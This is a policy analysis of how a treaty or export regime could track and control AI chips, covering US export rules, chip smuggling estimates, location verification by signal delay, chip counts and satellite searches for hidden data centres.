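Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to be the best products it could make within the US government's limits on what companies could sell. The government then took a year to restrict the A800 and H800. It restricted the H20 about 18 months after the 2023 rule.

Members of a treaty could remove much of this incentive by banning the production of such chips at home as well as their export. They could also require approval for each new design before a factory made it, instead of only publishing a limit. But they would have to agree on every change to the treaty's definition, perhaps while one of them was benefiting from a gap in it. The United States can change its own definition without such agreement, and did so partly for trade reasons.

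A definition based on memory capacity and bandwidth as well as computing speed would have covered the H20 from the start. It would also cover many more harmless machines, including those that companies use to run databases, which are much like the workstation in the previous section.

### Chips built for inference

Some chips do not fit any of these measures well because their designers built them only for inference. Groq, an American company, built its public inference service on a chip it calls the language processing unit, or LPU. The first version has no high-bandwidth memory. It keeps weights in about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at up to 80,000 GB a second, 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. GlobalFoundries makes this version with a 14-nanometre process, which is several generations old and doesn't need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

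An authority that tried to track every new AI chip by watching only TSMC, the three memory companies and ASML's best customers would miss the LPU. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has had a 14-nanometre process since 2019, so a state could in principle make similar chips without those suppliers.

The US definition does cover the LPU when it is meant for data centres, because 750 trillion eight-bit operations a second give it a TPP of 6,000. But several of the newer tests misjudge it:

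- The January 2026 rule measures bandwidth only to DRAM, the type of memory that sits outside the processor. The LPU's fast memory is a different type, so almost none of its bandwidth counts.
- The Bureau tells factories to presume that a chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled data-centre chip. A factory can often rebut this by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the LPU has about 27 billion.
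- The controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, traces to a rule of December 2024, do not affect a chip that has none.

The LPU's weakness is its small memory. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need nearly 2,200 LPUs, compared with seven H100s. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 42 LPUs, with less than 10 GB of memory in total, or enough H20s to provide more than 10,000 GB. Because the limit is based on computing speed, it would therefore allow someone to run a model about a thousand times larger on H20s than on LPUs.

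The LPU is not much of a threat in a small hidden cluster, but other designs could combine cheap, ordinary memory with circuits built for inference. An authority would have to examine each new type of chip, work out which models a given number of them could run, and repeat the analysis as models changed.

### Why inference-only chips would not help

Scher and Thiergart suggest starting work early on chips that can do only inference, or only selected AI tasks. Inference-only chips could be very useful for enforcing a limit on training. If most of the world's new chips could not train a model, inspectors could concentrate on those that could, and companies could keep serving their customers.

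Inference-only chips would not stop someone from running a banned model, since that is inference too. An inference-only chip would need the same things as any other chip to block the model: an allow-list and protection against tampering by its owner. Replacing general-purpose chips with inference-only ones could make the problem worse if the inference-only chips were cheaper and more people bought them.

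A manufacturer could go further and build one approved model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. Such a chip could not run a different large model, so an authority would have little reason to watch it. But its owner would need new hardware for each new model, and the millions of programmable chips already in use could still run whatever their owners loaded.

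## What export controls show about keeping track of chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to control where AI chips end up, so it gives some idea of how many chips an authority might lose track of.

A treaty might keep track of chips better or worse than the American export controls have. China never agreed to those controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. The Bureau of Industry and Security has very few resources for catching smugglers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the Trump administration hadn't been enforcing the anti-smuggling rules it inherited. A treaty whose members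 helped to police it would probably lose fewer chips to smuggling. However, the known smugglers are mostly middlemen seeking profit, while a state that wanted a secret cluster could use its customs officers and intelligence services to get one.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that in a typical smuggling operation, a shell company imports chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found that Chinese universities were acquiring restricted chips.

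Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch used two kinds of evidence. The first is about diversion, meaning chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total:

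- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The indictment says that most of the servers went on to China, but it explicitly traces only $510 million of them there.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found about 86,000. Epoch counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has counted every one of the company's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

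The second kind of evidence comes from the market inside China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch estimated that each seller sells roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, multiplied that by the likely number of sellers, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

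Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give similar totals. Epoch ran both through a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. Epoch then averaged the two methods' results, giving more weight to the diversion method.

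| Method | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

### How far to trust the estimate

The diversion method's estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. The total is 600,000 if they found 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they found 10 per cent.

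Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch chose a middle value of about 25 per cent, partly because that is the estimated detection rate for tax evasion, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. (One of its notes gives the top of the range as 60 per cent.)

The total would also fall considerably if Megaspeed's missing chips were found. Epoch allowed for this by letting the number of Megaspeed's chips that reached China range from zero to 50,000.

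The two methods are not fully independent either. The Financial Times found Supermicro servers on the Chinese market in 2025, and some may be the same ones that appear in the indictment. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone, but the narrower range is less justified if both could be wrong for the same reason. Epoch's result is close to the 452,000 H100-equivalents obtained by combining earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. But Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

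Later evidence suggests that smuggling has continued. The New York Times found that a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on a US blacklist, supplied at least $5.6 billion of advanced American AI technology to China between April 2024 and February 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026). Some of this total may overlap with the Megaspeed case, because the subsidiary was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

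In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor" compared with the computing power China already has, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The company was responding to Lava, a security firm that had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs on internet addresses apparently in China. Lava warned that the addresses could be misleading and that its finding did not prove any violation.

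Nvidia's figure counts only the smuggling that courts have dealt with, while Epoch tries to include undetected smuggling. Nvidia's figure is also a share of its own sales, and a small share of those could be a large share of China's chips. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production. The publicly alleged diversions alone would add nearly a quarter to that.

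The dispute is mostly about whether smuggling helps China compete with the United States, and competing takes a large number of chips. An authority trying to block one dangerous model would have to worry about far fewer. The low end of Epoch's range is equivalent to about 211,000 physical chips. If each had 80 GB of memory, they could hold about 16,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter.

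### Working out where a chip is

The main proposal for catching smugglers is location verification, which means checking roughly where a chip is after its sale. Satellite positioning would not work well, because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and owners could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. The leading alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. It needs a network of landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. A check would go like this:

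1. A landmark server sends the chip a message containing a new random number.
2. The chip signs the message with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied. The random number confirms that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server uses the time the reply took to calculate how far away the chip could be.

No signal can travel faster than light, so the largest possible distance is

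*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres, *c* is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), and *t* is the time in milliseconds between sending the message and receiving the reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Johor in Malaysia, and a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither place. But it might not be in Johor either, because Bangkok and Jakarta are also within 1,500 km of Singapore.

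If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, which is far enough for it to be in Shanghai. But it could still be in Johor, because a slow connection or the time the chip takes to sign the message would also delay the reply. So a fast reply can prove that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply is only a reason for inspectors to check where the chip is.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Someone with a chip in Shanghai could not fool the check by passing the messages through a computer in Johor, because the reply would still have to come from Shanghai. Copying the chip's private key to a device near Singapore would work, so the check is secure only if the key can't be extracted.

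Places near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about a millisecond.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected won't reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using signal delays as a first check, and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong.

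Location verification shows where a chip is but not what it is running, so a chip could run a banned model in its licensed data centre and still pass every location check. An authority restricting models could use the method to detect when a covered chip leaves its declared site or stops responding, but it would need other controls to monitor or limit what the chip runs.

### The cost of checking

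IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate for the landmark servers, with 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The real cost may be lower, because a demonstration on H100s used ordinary rented Google servers. All of these sums are far less than the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case.

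The most recent comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It concludes that message-based checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections and would scale better as companies install more chips. A server can check one more chip at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to it. CSET also judged these checks more robust than video inspections, mailing chips back for examination, or inventory software.

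CSET still wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", and expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, not to stop smuggling altogether. It warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's significant shortcomings. CSET also recommends that one body track each chip's intended location, even after a resale, and that a trusted third party run the servers.

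### Tracking becomes a requirement

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a version there. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. It would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations, make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

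The Act would let the Commerce Department choose facility inspections or statements from companies instead of location checks by signal. Rehman points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so owners might have time to remove evidence. The deadline was 180 days after enactment in the original bill and is now up to a year.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,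 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary tool for data centres to monitor their GPUs. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends readings to Nvidia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that month that Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

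On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which would let them show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

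This is a real change, but coverage is still modest. Epoch's middle estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, over four times 100,000. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement. It adds that the tool's cryptographic attestation works on Blackwell and newer chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. A shell company that plans to disappear would have little reason to keep the software running.

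Congress seems likely to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the Chip Security Act needed to join the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Two related measures will go with it:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would restrict the equipment that Chinese factories use to make chips.

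Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though it had not yet passed this one.

Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Like Petrie's expiring licences, this could make a smuggled chip useless to its buyer until somebody defeated the check, but it could not block an individual model.

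### Renting a chip abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in another country and sending its work over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Epoch's estimate doesn't include them because it counts only chips that physically enter China. Location verification would correctly show that a rented chip was in Malaysia, but not that the customer was in Beijing.

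The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting chips as "a path of least resistance" around limits on physical exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing services, because the supplier ships nothing to the user.

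The November 2026 rule reversed this with its limit of about 750 H100s for Chinese-headquartered companies. It also applies to chips already in place, so a data centre that starts renting more than the limit to such companies needs a new authorisation, even if it bought the chips legally for another purpose. A supplier that cannot find out who owns the data centre's customers must resolve that before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence.

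The rule also targets smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. McGuire welcomes these controls but expects smugglers to move to other countries. He wants the US government to at least know about any purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is.

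He also points to a large gap. The remote-access limit does not apply to data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rented work from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

The limit itself is a problem for inference. McGuire argues that about 800 H100s are few compared with the thousands or more that companies use to train or run frontier models, but they are enough to run dozens of copies of a large model.

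Even after the fact, it can be hard to tell whether a company smuggled its chips or rented them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, found signs that developers had trained several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, on Blackwell chips. Training software starts by filling a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the chip has, and traces of the pattern survive in the published weights. Researchers can use these traces to identify the type of chip, but not its location or owner.

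Renting would be less of a problem for an authority that controlled what each chip could run. If a covered chip in Malaysia could run only models on an allow-list, no customer anywhere could use it to run a banned one. Rules about location and ownership leave a gap for renters because closing it requires establishing who is using the chip.

### Chips from outside the regime

American tracking rules do not cover chips that China designs and makes itself. The Chinese government discourages companies from buying American AI chips so that a domestic industry, currently led by Huawei, can grow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The government has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and reportedly often ignores illegal imports. In September 2025, Transformer described Chinese chips as far behind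 American ones in quality and quantity, but also reported efforts to triple China's AI chip output the following year.

Besides using Chinese factories, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This complicates any plan to track new chips from the factory. TSMC is the most obvious place to watch, and it presumably knew how many chips it was making, but it allegedly failed to establish who they were for.

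The November rule is meant to prevent a repeat. Factories now need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list. McGuire says Chinese designers also need a licence for most chips made with a 14-nanometre process or better, even if they say the chips are for phones. The rule could work at TSMC because the company depends on American technology and wants to keep its American customers. The United States has much less influence over a Chinese factory making chips for Huawei. The Match Act would pressure the Netherlands and Japan to stop supplying such factories with advanced equipment, but it would not control the chips those factories can already make.

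### Whether other states would accept the controls

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, meaning hidden ways for the US government to get into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Measuring a delay requires neither, and it reveals only a chip's rough location, not the data it is processing.

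The suspicion is still understandable. Fleet Intelligence sends information about a customer's chips to an American company that supports using that information in US government audits. Monitoring software can also leak data. Lava found the apparently Chinese GPUs because their owners had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, where anyone could read the chips' model names and identifying numbers. Foster's licences would give Beijing a stronger reason to object, since an American authority could refuse to renew them.

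Transformer notes that buyers who distrust American controls may turn to Huawei. Stricter tracking could then reduce the share of the world's chips it covers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but the danger is serious because Beijing has a policy of replacing American chips.

Shared control, such as Petrie and colleagues' scheme using signatures from several parties, might be more acceptable. But China would still have to trust that an American-designed chip contained no hidden functions, and the United States would have to trust controls on chips designed by Huawei and made in a Chinese factory.

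## Counts of the world's AI chips and searches for hidden ones

To work out what share of the world's AI chips it covers, an authority needs to know how many there are. Chip companies don't consistently publish the number they have sold, so researchers estimate it from financial reports. Epoch AI has done much of this work, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on its figures.

### Counting chips from sales figures

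By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch estimates most of this total from revenue. For Nvidia's chips, its *Methodology* starts with the company's revenue from data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch splits that revenue between types of chip, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For example, if H100s and H200s sell for an average of $25,000, $20 billion of revenue means about 800,000 chips.

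The results are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 676,000 to 930,000. The range for this one product line in one quarter spans 254,000 chips, which is more than 1 per cent of the world's stock (about 200,000). Comparing public sales estimates with the number of chips that states declared would therefore not reveal that 1 per cent of all chips were missing. An authority that could read the manufacturers' own records would be much better able to detect such a gap.

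The total covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller designers such as Groq, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says these five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The total includes worn-out chips, which probably makes little difference because most of the stock is new. It also includes chips that haven't been installed yet. Epoch estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

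The stock is now much larger. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers must have added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they added 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total would pass 50 million by the end of the year, though this is only a rough projection. Recent sales are consistent with very fast growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

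### Chips and H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite both figures but mistakenly describe them as numbers of frontier AI chips.

The number of physical chips can differ from the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimates for the first quarter of 2024 add up to about 1.75 million chips but only 0.92 million H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were slower than an H100. Google's TPU v5e accounted for 416,000 of the chips but only 83,000 of the H100-equivalents. Newer chips can each count as more than one H100-equivalent. Broadcom's 2 million H100-equivalents in 2026 consisted of about 800,000 TPUs.

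H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of memory. Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, which count as 21,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory as 167,000 H100s.

In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference capacity that includes memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed alone grew 2.6-fold. A regime for restricting inference that counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

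### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their share was about 14 million H100-equivalents. A treaty that included the United States could therefore cover most chips by dealing with these five companies.

The owners of AI chips often rent them to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. An authority would need the owners' cooperation to install controls and the tenants' records to check what the chips were doing.

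Epoch also uses customs records to estimate where chips go. It estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself.

Epoch AI estimated who owns AI chips by dividing up total sales. It did not follow each chip, though Koopmanschap and Barten's statement that it traced chips to their owners could suggest that. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch checks these shares against the companies' total spending on equipment, as its *Methodology* for ownership describes. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part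 of Meta's spending during an AI boom. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

This is a sensible way to study an industry, but only an inventory could show whether a particular company has all the chips it bought.

### Unknown owners, unknown locations and hidden chips

Epoch's figures leave 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. About 1.12 million went to Chinese companies, which Epoch doesn't list individually. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies, some of them known, and to unidentified buyers. Most of these owners are probably ordinary businesses that were too small or too private to appear in the data.

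Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This figure is a judgement, and elsewhere they give a range of hundreds of thousands to millions. They treat the million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if known owners report all their chips and Epoch's total is about right.

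Smugglers probably moved some of the missing chips. Epoch's ownership data does not include smuggling into China, so smuggled chips are presumably mixed in with those of other unnamed owners. Epoch separately estimates the number of smuggled chips, and its middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would account for a large part of the missing million. Beijing could declare these chips if it joined a treaty, so they are not necessarily hidden from everyone.

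Outside researchers may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified buildings containing 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's *Methodology* for its database of data centres puts the share at 46 per cent as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Part of the increase may be because the newer figure is a share of the computing power in operation, while Koopmanschap and Barten used a share of everything sold. Many of the chips in buildings that Epoch hasn't found belong to Microsoft, Google and other companies that know where their chips are.

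Epoch hasn't located 54 per cent of the world's AI chips, but that doesn't mean they are hidden. Epoch is a private institute that concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and it cannot demand an inventory. An authority that asked every owner to declare its sites would probably locate most chips within months. The chips that matter most are those whose owners would decide not to declare them, and nobody has published a credible estimate of their number.

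### How researchers find a data centre

To find AI data centres, Epoch starts with news reports, company announcements and databases, then looks at satellite images and local permits. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. When Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While searching for a Meta site in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

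The cooling equipment also indicates how much electricity the chips use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the amount stated in a permit. But Epoch once calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

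Epoch thinks its estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. For a site with 100,000 H100s, that means an estimate between about 71,000 and 140,000. Satellite images can therefore confirm that a declared site exists and is roughly the right size, but they can't show whether it contains a few thousand extra chips.

Satellite images are useful for checking what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with public announcements about them and found inconsistencies. The study concentrated on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may be in existing buildings without obvious signs. Epoch likewise warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power,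 and that a standard Amazon building with no visible fans can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Why small sites are harder to find

An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt. Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure to work out what an authority would be looking for at different sizes. The last column of the table is based on a model that needs eight H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What has similar equipment or power use | Copies of the model |
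|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and campuses | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 125 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | 12 |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building is suspicious because, in the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

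A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the same sort of cooling equipment as hotels. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have air-conditioning units similar to the ones it uses. A single server with eight H100s would draw about eight kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike most offices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW (100 kilowatts). An authority could perhaps visit every site above 10 MW, but it would have far more trouble identifying the smaller ones, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets also use 100 kilowatts around the clock.

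The methods also require different amounts of cooperation. Any state can buy satellite images of another, but it needs permission to fly drones there and help from electricity companies to see their records. Instruments that detect vibrations or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building, so a state can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Informants might reveal a site of any size, though a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

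Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They don't think anyone could be fully confident that a state trying to hide its sites had none with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW depends on one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

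Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. If the program could recognise a third of small data centres, it would still miss all four about 20 per cent of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

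The limit may also be too optimistic. The detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot when someone is searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 in a country with five million commercial buildings, inspectors would have 5,000 false leads to follow up. A program that recognises ordinary data centres might also do worse with disguised ones.

Even if inspectors could find every site above 1 MW, a hidden site just below that size could run over 100 copies of a model that needs eight H100s. For inference, then, it doesn't matter much whether the smallest site inspectors can really find is 3 MW or 10 MW.

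### Which task fails first

Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks, tracking new chips and controlling known ones, apply to each chip individually. Following every chip from the factory to a monitored building works as well when a violation takes ten chips as when it takes 10,000, and so does the monitoring equipment on each chip. Costs would rise, because more owners would have enough chips to break the rule. Small secret chip factories might also eventually become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these factories would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters supplied by them.

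Smaller hidden sites are harder to find, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to fail first. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on controlling known chips. Two include no measures for finding hidden facilities. Only three limit a cluster's computing speed, and the strictest limit, in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is 16 H100s, which is still twice as many as an eight-chip model needs.

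The argument about searches is convincing, but the other two tasks are probably less secure than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Suppose buyers add 33 million H100-equivalents in a year and the authority tracks 99.9 per cent of them. It would lose 33,000, enough to run over 4,000 copies of an eight-chip model. That would be an excellent result for a limit on large training runs, but a serious failure for a ban on running a small model. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed falls, but they say tracking does not break down at any particular cluster size. That is true of the method, but the authority could still safely lose fewer chips as the cluster size falls.

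They also assume that members carry out the measures properly. Their analysis doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or any legal or commercial obstacles. Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy from TSMC, which suggests that even the most closely watched factory can supply a barred customer.

### Gaming cards

Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to others to study whether consumer GPUs and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement. Their optimism about controlling known chips depends partly on their stated condition that the regime covers only AI accelerators, which excludes general-purpose chips with no built-in security.

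Adding gaming cards would undermine all three tasks. Shops sell the cards to people who use them at home, so the authority couldn't track each one to a monitored building. It also couldn't cut the power to a dangerous site without cutting off somebody's house. And a search would be hopeless, because the computer would look like those in neighbouring homes.

Which chips need to be counted depends on the model. If a model fits on a single card, every card that can run it counts as a capable chip. If people own 20 million such cards, the authority would cover only half of the hardware that could run the model, even if it controlled all 20 million H100-equivalents in data centres.

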